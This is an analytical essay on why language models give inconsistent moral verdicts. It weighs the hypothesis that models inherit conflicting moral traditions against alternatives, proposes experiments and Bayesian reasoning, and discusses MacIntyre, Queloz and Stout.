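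The researchers defined moral robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to the same question. It ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4, whose repeated answers typically varied by 0.3 points, to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers typically varied by 0.01 points. Moral susceptibility, the standard deviation between characters' average answers, ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04.

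Model family accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale, while model size had no systematic effect. Susceptibility showed no clear pattern by family. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness depends mainly on post-training and susceptibility mainly on pre-training, for which different developers use much of the same text.

The data do not support this division. Models in the same family usually share a developer's choices about both pre-training and post-training, so a strong family pattern could have either cause. Similar susceptibility across families could also have either cause, because all these developers train their assistants to follow instructions, and a request to play a character is an instruction. It is also uncertain whether the family pattern is really absent. Family accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in susceptibility,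 while sorting 15 models into six groups at random would account for 36 per cent on average (5/14). With so few models, the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.137), or it could be a real family effect that the study was too small to confirm.

The two measures also differ from contradiction as defined here. Robustness is close to the inverse of the noise floor. Susceptibility measures how much the answers change when the prompt asks for a different character, and in that case they should change. It shows that models can express many moral outlooks on request, but not whether a harmless change of wording can bring out a different one.

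There is better evidence that post-training can determine which values a model expresses. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample conversations, generally established their values. Preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, rarely changed those values afterwards. But post-training can settle a model's values without making its verdicts consistent. Moore and colleagues found that assistants were generally less consistent than their base models.

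Researchers can separate the effects of pre-training and post-training by cross-tuning, a method that *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes for cognitive biases. To apply it here, they would take two base models, A and B, and give each two courses of post-training, X and Y. A with X should resemble B with X if post-training determines robustness, or A with Y if pre-training does. Even a clear result in favour of pre-training would not identify conflicting moral text as the cause, because base models differ in many other ways.

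### An experiment on moral text

To test that cause directly, researchers could train small models from scratch on invented moral texts. The models would all receive the same factual and arithmetic text, and the same amount of moral text in one of three forms:

- One tradition. Every text puts need before promises, and explains what kind of life this serves and how to answer objections.
- Two intact traditions. Half of the texts put need first and half put promises first, and each text gives the full reasoning of its own side.
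- Fragments. The sentences are the same as in the two intact traditions, but the researchers have separated and shuffled them, so that verdicts appear without their reasons and a single document may draw on both sides.

The two intact traditions and the fragments contain equal numbers of verdicts for and against each act, so they conflict to the same degree but differ in how whole the sources are. The two traditions also need the same mix of styles, since a model might otherwise favour one for its style, such as a closer resemblance to newspaper writing.

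The models would then judge new dilemmas, such as the one about the house and the one about the teacher's letters. Researchers would reword each dilemma to avoid words typical of either side, and would also give a model two dilemmas in one conversation.

| Hypothesis | One dilemma in two wordings | Two dilemmas in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Generic non-robustness | The flip rate is the same whichever moral text the model learned from | The models are equally likely to favour the same side twice |
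| Weak inheritance | Two traditions and fragments both cause more flips than one tradition | There is no reason to expect fragments to differ from two intact traditions |
| Strong inheritance | Two traditions and fragments both cause more flips than one tradition | Fragments make a model less likely to favour the same side twice than two intact traditions do |

A model might allow the sale of the house half the time whether it learned from two intact traditions or from fragments, so the second test compares its verdicts on two dilemmas. A model that has learned two intact traditions should tend to stay in the one it started with, and so favour need in both dilemmas or the promise in both. A model that has learned from fragments which taught it no connection between the two verdicts will favour the same side in both dilemmas only about half the time.

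Wordings that do use a tradition's vocabulary need a separate analysis, because with them intact traditions could cause more flips than fragments do. Suppose a model that has learned both traditions allows the sale 95 per cent of the time when the question mentions need, and 5 per cent of the time when it mentions what a son owes his mother. Its verdicts under the two wordings will differ about 90 per cent of the time. For a model trained on fragments that allows the sale 50 per cent of the time under both wordings, the verdicts will differ only 50 per cent of the time, and all of that difference is noise floor.

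All three hypotheses predict equal consistency on the factual and arithmetic questions, since that part of the text is identical. If models trained on fragments were less consistent on these questions too, the shuffled text would have made them less stable in general. Shuffling the single-tradition text in the same way would be a further check, because it breaks up the reasoning without adding conflict.

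Given the results in mathematics and biography, an even split between two moral traditions would probably produce divided verdicts. Varying the split, for example from 50–50 to 80–20 and 95–5, would be more informative because it would show how quickly the contradictions disappear. Another set of models could be trained on a single moral tradition and two conflicting chronicles of an invented kingdom. If their answers about the kingdom's history flipped as often as the first models' moral verdicts, conflict would have the same effect whatever the subject. Giving every model the same post-training would then show how much of the difference between models remains in an assistant.

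Computing power should not be a serious obstacle. One part of Krestnikov's work, which included models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, took about 45 hours on a single graphics processor for 81 runs. Writing the moral texts would be harder. Both biography experiments used versions of GPT-4 to generate text, but a language model asked to write in a single moral tradition might include views from others, so people would have to check the verdicts and reasons. The stories would also have to be very simple, since even Krestnikov's models with 86 million parameters never solved a multi-step arithmetic problem correctly.

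## What would each possible result show about the origin of moral contradictions?

A fair comparison of moral and non-moral questions could have at least five outcomes. The flip rates in this table are invented, with the noise floor already subtracted. We assume the questions are alike in length and answer format, and that the contested questions are equally contested in every domain.

| Outcome | Settled facts | Contested facts | Art criticism | Settled moral | Contested moral |
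|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inconsistency everywhere | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Moral like aesthetic, above factual | 5% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Inconsistency follows source conflict | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Moral answers steadier | 8% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 6% |
| Moral excess | 5% | 8% | 8% | 5% | 20% |

### Equal inconsistency everywhere

If a model reverses its judgments about promises no more often than its answers about capitals and paintings, general inconsistency is enough to explain the moral reversals. The training text may still contain a great deal of moral conflict, but this result gives no evidence that the conflict makes the model contradict itself more often.

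Equal rates can still have different causes. A model might flip on factual questions because it misreads the new wording, and on moral ones because the wording selects one of two outlooks. The joint-flip test could detect this, since a new wording would then move many moral verdicts towards need at once, while the factual flips would stay scattered. The rates would also be equal only within the margin of error, so a slightly higher rate of moral flips could go unnoticed.

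### Moral and aesthetic questions alike

If a model is consistent on facts, even contested ones, but inconsistent on both ethics and art criticism, disagreement among the sources can't be the whole explanation. People disagree just as much about some factual questions about Homer. The cause would have to be something that ethics and criticism share. Both have rival schools with their own premises, and both use broad words such as "good", which may be why Cho and colleagues found moral value influencing other ratings. Post-training may also teach a model to be equally non-committal about both.

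Conflicting traditions could still explain the contradictions, but they would be traditions of evaluation in general. MacIntyre's history is about morality, so extending it to painting would require a separate history of criticism.

A study needs to include contested facts to distinguish this result from the next one, because the second and third rows of the table are almost identical outside the contested facts column.

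### Inconsistency that follows disagreement

In the third row, the model contradicts itself wherever its sources contradict each other. This supports weak inheritance, which predicts that pattern for morality. But the same thing happens with Homer and with paintings, so moral contradictions would be one case of a general rule about learning from contradictory text. The result gives no evidence that moral conflict has an effect of its own.

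The result is also only a correlation. A question's difficulty may divide the people who write about it and separately leave the model with a small margin. To check this, researchers could compare easy questions on which texts disagree with difficult ones on which they agree. Texts conflict about whether a tomato is a vegetable because cooks and botanists classify it differently, but the question isn't hard. By contrast, every textbook may state a difficult theorem the same way. If the model answers inconsistently about the tomato but not about the theorem, source conflict is the better explanation. An experiment that changes the training text would be more convincing.

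### Moral answers steadier than the rest

If a model is more consistent about promises than about Homer, the most likely reason is post-training, because developers take particular care over moral answers. In that case, the argument for the inheritance hypothesis fails at its fourth premise, that post-training leaves much of the conflict in place, though the earlier premises could still be true.

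Testing the base model would show which explanation is right. If it contradicts itself on moral questions and the assistant built from it does not, the model inherited a conflict that later training removed. If the base model is already consistent, either one outlook dominates the moral text it was trained on or the conflict in that text never produced contradictory verdicts. In the table, answers to contested moral questions still flip three times as often as answers to settled ones, so conflict in the training text could explain some of the few remaining contradictions.

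Steadiness may also come from evasion. An assistant that always replies that it depends on your values will never contradict itself.

### A moral excess

Only the last row would seem to favour a specifically moral explanation. It counts against general instability, which should affect facts and art too. It is also hard to explain with the simplest form of weak inheritance, in which flips are proportional to source conflict, because the contested facts have as much source conflict as the moral questions but flip much less.

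A defender of the inheritance hypothesis can add that moral words are often used more by one side of a dispute than the other. Writers who dwell on what a son owes his mother tend to reach one verdict about the house, while those who dwell on medical need tend to reach the other. Scholars who disagree about Homer mostly use the same words for the poems, so rewording a question about the *Iliad* gives a model less of a cue to one side's answer. If so, the excess should appear when researchers replace one moral description with another, and largely disappear when they change only a neutral frame such as "Is it true that …?"

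If the excess is just as large under neutral frames, other causes become more likely. The moral questions may have differed from the rest in some way the researchers missed, or post-training may have left the model's answers to them less settled.

### How far one result should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose we begin by thinking that inheritance and generic non-robustness are equally likely and that one of them must be the explanation. Suppose also that a study would find a moral excess with probability 0.6 if inheritance were true and 0.2 if generic non-robustness were, where the 0.2 allows for chance and badly matched questions. These numbers are invented. When the study does find an excess,

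P(inheritance | excess) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

If the study had found no excess, the probability of that result would have been 0.4 under inheritance and 0.8 under general inconsistency, and the probability of inheritance would have fallen to 0.33. If a second study with the same probabilities but different models and questions also found an excess, the probability of inheritance would rise from 0.75 to 0.9. Repeating the first study with the same questions should change our estimate less, because any flaw in the questions would affect both studies.

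The 0.75 probability for inheritance assumes that there are only two hypotheses. Suppose a third one also gives the excess a probability of 0.6, and all three start at one third. After the result, inheritance and the third hypothesis are each at 43 per cent, and generic non-robustness is at 14 per cent. Inheritance is still three times as probable as generic non-robustness, but the third hypothesis has gained just as much. Even if the third hypothesis starts at only 10 per cent, with the other two at 45 per cent each, it reduces the final probability of inheritance from 75 to 64 per cent.

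The same arithmetic shows why no single outcome establishes strong inheritance. Suppose the original 0.5 for inheritance consists of 0.1 for the strong version and 0.4 for conflict between sources that are not fragments. Both predict an excess with probability 0.6, since the number of flips doesn't depend on why the sources conflict. Observing an excess therefore raises the strong version to 0.15 and the other to 0.60, which leaves the strong version still only a quarter as probable. Every outcome in the table has this limitation unless there is a reason to expect different flip rates from fragments and intact traditions.

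The calculation also treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive. Some of a model's contradictions may be inherited and others not, in which case it would be more useful to estimate the share of each.

### Truths that do not support each other

A serious third hypothesis comes from philosophy. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that all true things belong to a "relatively simple web of truth" and that lies do not fit into it. A model trained on flawed text might therefore be able to work out what is true. Queloz argues that there is less reason to hope for this in ethics.

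1. Truths about the world are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other, and coherent, meaning that some of them give reasons to believe others.
2. A model can in principle use these connections to fill gaps in its training text and correct errors.
3. Truths about what is valuable, or about what people ought to do, may not be connected in this way.
4. To that extent, a model has less help in filling gaps and correcting errors about values.

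He illustrates the first two steps with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid has a single cross, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Someone lists facts about the grid, then deletes the fact that the cross is not in the right-hand column. You can still infer the deleted fact from three that remain: there is one cross, it is in neither the top nor the bottom row, and it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row.

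Connections between claims also expose errors. If several witnesses agree on a false story, a careful detective will probably find that it conflicts with an established fact, and can then reconsider everything those witnesses said. Queloz thinks a model could in principle treat unreliable documents the same way.

The third step rests on value pluralism, a view held by Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, among others. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, which we cannot reduce to a single value such as happiness. Some of them are incompatible, so more liberty may mean less equality however well we arrange things. There is often no common unit for weighing them and no general rule for ranking them. We should therefore not expect the truths about values to form a single system. Queloz quotes Thomas Nagel, who says that truths in science and history have to fit together, whereas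 "our evaluative beliefs are not part of the attempt to describe a single world".

The practical difference appears when two beliefs conflict. Someone who believes that Paris is both west and east of Prague has made a mistake, and should trust both beliefs less until they find it. The man with the house may believe that he ought to sell because his sister needs help, and that he ought not to because of his promise. A pluralist says both beliefs can be true, and that discovering the conflict is no reason to doubt either. If the man sells, his promise will still matter, and he may rightly feel regret or look for a way to make amends.

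Queloz's argument suggests an explanation of the moral excess, though it concerns gaps and errors in a model's picture of morality rather than rewording. If an odd wording inclines a model to deny that Canberra is Australia's capital, much of what it has learned about the country's parliament and embassies counteracts the effect. Less of what it has learned would counteract a wording that inclines it to put need above promises. Moral verdicts would then flip more often than factual ones even if the sources disagreed equally about both.

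### How strong is this rival reading?

One objection is that science isn't a single system either. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes it as a patchwork of models, each suited to its own domain. Queloz answers that scientific truths are still largely consistent within a discipline, and that the models all describe one natural world. Cartwright herself pictures the sciences as separate balloons tied to the same ground. Queloz thinks ethics has no equivalent of that ground.

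Many moral philosophers reject pluralism. Utilitarians regard apparently different values as forms of one value, utility, which we can add up. Kantians hold that when two obligations seem to conflict, only one of them is real. If either view is right, moral truths may be as systematic as facts about geography.

The dispute matters less for language models than it seems to, because a model learns about morality only from text. If every moral text in its corpus followed the same utilitarian principles, the verdicts would support each other and the model could use the connections between them, even if utilitarianism were false. The corpus would still contain conflicting verdicts if utilitarianism were true but writers disagreed about it. To explain a model's contradictions, we therefore need to know how well the moral statements in its training text support each other. Even on a pluralist view,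 they do so somewhat. For example, if a man may sell a house to pay for his sister's operation, a woman in the same position may sell one to pay for her brother's.

Pluralism doesn't justify contradictory verdicts either. A pluralist can consistently say that the man may sell and that the broken promise is a real loss. Queloz agrees with the philosopher Ruth Chang that we can compare two values without a common unit and have good reasons for putting one first in a particular case. So a model that allows the sale under one wording and forbids it under another has failed to reach a stable judgement, and the inconsistency doesn't reflect the complexity of morality. The lack of connections can at most explain why nothing corrected it.

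The greatest weakness of this reading is that the mechanism may hardly operate yet. Queloz himself says that current models probably use the connections between truths "only to a limited extent", because training rewards consistency only indirectly. A model that makes little use of these connections in geography loses little if they are missing in ethics. Krestnikov's results also suggest that the mechanism is weak, since only his larger models favoured correct solutions over scattered errors that don't support each other, and they did so only modestly. But his models were tiny compared with those that reason at length before answering, which may do more checking.

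Researchers could separate missing support from moral conflict by testing isolated facts. The location of Prague bears on hundreds of other facts, while the winner of a village raffle in 1950 bears on almost none. If documents disagreed equally about both, and the model knew both equally well, missing support should make its answers about the raffle less consistent. The missing-support hypothesis also predicts that art criticism will be about as unstable as ethics, since judgements of paintings are evaluative too. It therefore fits the second row of the table better than the last, where ethics is less stable than both criticism and fact.

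Queloz's explanation also overlaps with the inheritance hypothesis. He cites MacIntyre when he describes the moral landscape as inherited from many traditions that cultural change has jumbled together. On that view, the same history could have produced both conflicting texts and values that don't form a system.

### From contradiction to fragmentation

A model can be consistent and still have a fragmented morality. MacIntyre claims that moral language has lost the context that made it intelligible. Counting contradictions does not measure intelligibility. Suppose post-training teaches an assistant to always forbid the sale of the house. When a user asks why, it replies that a promise to the dying is binding, and when the user asks why that is, it repeats the answer. It never contradicts itself, just as the islanders in MacIntyre's story about taboo may have agreed perfectly about what was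 forbidden, though they could not explain why.

A better test would check whether a model understands what a rule is for. Suppose the mother asked for the promise so that her daughter would always have a home, and the daughter would now rather have the operation. Someone who understands the point of the promise can see that selling the house may serve her wishes better than keeping it. It would be worrying if the model forbade the sale as firmly as before and never mentioned the reason for the promise, because it may then be treating the rule as a remnant.

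The test needs a non-moral comparison, such as a rule to keep a medicine in the fridge, applied to a new version that is stable at room temperature. If a model ignores the purpose of both this rule and the moral one, it has a general problem with taking purposes into account. An unchanged moral verdict is not conclusive in any case, because some people think a promise is binding whatever its purpose was.

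MacIntyre's later work makes the strong version even harder to test. In *What More Needs to Be Said?*, a reply to his critics, MacIntyre (2008) says that his explanation of modern disagreement in *After Virtue* was inadequate because he was trying to avoid metaphysics. He thinks he should have argued that modern culture lost the concept of an end, the state towards which a thing develops because of the kind of thing it is. In his view, questions about how to act have true or false answers only because human beings have such an end. Without the concept, moral judgements still have the form of true or false statements but only express attitudes.

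No test of a model's answers could rule out imitation of this kind, because the imitation uses the same words as the original. Even if a model explained the purpose of the mother's promise perfectly, MacIntyre could say it had copied the explanation from people who still had the concept, or from people who were imitating them.

The reply also gives a reason to expect few visible contradictions. MacIntyre argues that modern people make choices as separate individuals with their own preferences when they act as consumers and voters, but have to ask how to achieve shared goods in their families and workplaces. Keeping these parts of life separate reduces their inner conflict but also makes them less aware that they are divided. Such a person could be consistent within each setting while following different principles at the market and at home.

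A model could have the same pattern if the setting determined its outlook. It might treat the house as an asset when the question arises in financial planning, and as a family trust when it arises in a conversation about grief. Its answer would then rarely change when the question was reworded within one setting. To detect this dependence on setting, researchers would have to put the same dilemma in several settings and check that the settings add no morally relevant facts.

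### Critics of MacIntyre's inference

Some critics deny that endless moral disagreement needs a special explanation. MacIntyre reports that Timothy Chappell, following Stephen Mulhall, asks when it was ever otherwise and gives the assemblies of classical Athens and revolutionary France as examples. MacIntyre replies that he never denied the conflicts of the past. He says that people now argue as if there were an impersonal standard, while plainly having no hope of convincing their opponents by rational argument, and that this is peculiar to the present.

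If modern morality is not distinguished by how much people disagree, then the number of contradictions a model reproduces is not evidence for MacIntyre's account of modern morality. A model trained only on the speeches of Athenian politicians might contradict itself as often as one trained on modern text.

Jeffrey Stout gave a different reply in *Ethics after Babel* (1988). Quirk explains in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism* that this reply relies on Donald Davidson's theory of interpretation. To interpret other people as disagreeing with us about promises, we must assume they share many of our beliefs about what promises are. If they shared none, we would have no reason to translate their word as "promise". Two moral languages can therefore never be completely separate, and no dispute is hopeless in principle. Stout thinks modern societies share a thin consensus of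 moral platitudes and human rights language, and that this is enough for rational debate. In *Doing God in Public*, Rowland Jones (2011) quotes and defends Stout's judgement that MacIntyre underestimates how much people already agree about the good and overestimates how much agreement they need.

Quirk accepts much of the theory but doubts that platitudes settle anything. Two people may agree that one must not do evil to promote good and still disagree about a terrorist attack on an unjust regime, because one of them denies that killing its passive supporters is evil. To agree, they would need to share more specific principles or a skill in applying the general ones, and Quirk argues that such skills depend more on habits and practices than on stated beliefs. Similarly, the man with the house may find that everyone he asks agrees that promises matter and that the sick need help, but he still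 won't know from this whether to sell.

Stout also denies that fragments are useless. He calls the work of ethics *bricolage*, making something new out of whatever materials are at hand. On this view, a person or a model could assemble inherited pieces of many traditions into a coherent outlook, so fragmented sources need not lead to contradictory verdicts. *Ethics after Babel*, a review by a Kantian philosopher in the London Review of Books, objects that the pieces may be incompatible. Stout compares disagreement over abortion with disagreement among cosmologists about the origin of the universe. The reviewer replies that cosmologists lack data, while the two sides on abortion start from opposed principles that no new data would change, and that the principles as a whole cannot justify anything Stout assembles from them.

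The objection shows that an assembled outlook would have to exclude some inherited principles, but not that it would be inconsistent. A model that learned to put need before promises in every case would be consistent, even though it learned from conflicting materials. On MacIntyre's view, however, it could not have had a good reason for ranking them that way.

Stout goes further in his later book *Democracy and Tradition*. According to *Beyond Theologies of Resentment* (2006), he presents modern democracy as a tradition in its own right, richer and more complex than its critics and many of its defenders recognise. If he is right, many texts that appeal to rights come from a living tradition. They could still conflict with religious or utilitarian texts, and a model could inherit that conflict. Weak inheritance could therefore be true even if strong inheritance were false.

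Comment's *Reason Community and the Common Good* reports that Stout also criticizes MacIntyre for treating modern society as the product of Enlightenment ideas, so that it must be in ruins if those ideas failed. Stout denies that our social order is simply the expression of a philosophy. Seiriol Morgan makes a similar complaint, and MacIntyre answers that philosophers' ideas about the individual reflected changes in how people generally saw themselves. He says historians have partly described the changes in families, religion and work behind this shift, but nobody has yet written the history of how they are related.

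Strong inheritance therefore depends on a history that is still incomplete, and tests of language models cannot complete it. Researchers could help fill in part of it by collecting passages about promises from different centuries and measuring how many explain what keeping a promise is for. If the explanations became rarer while the rule stayed common, that would look like the loss MacIntyre describes. But writers often leave out what their readers already believe, so older texts might contain few explanations because everyone knew them.
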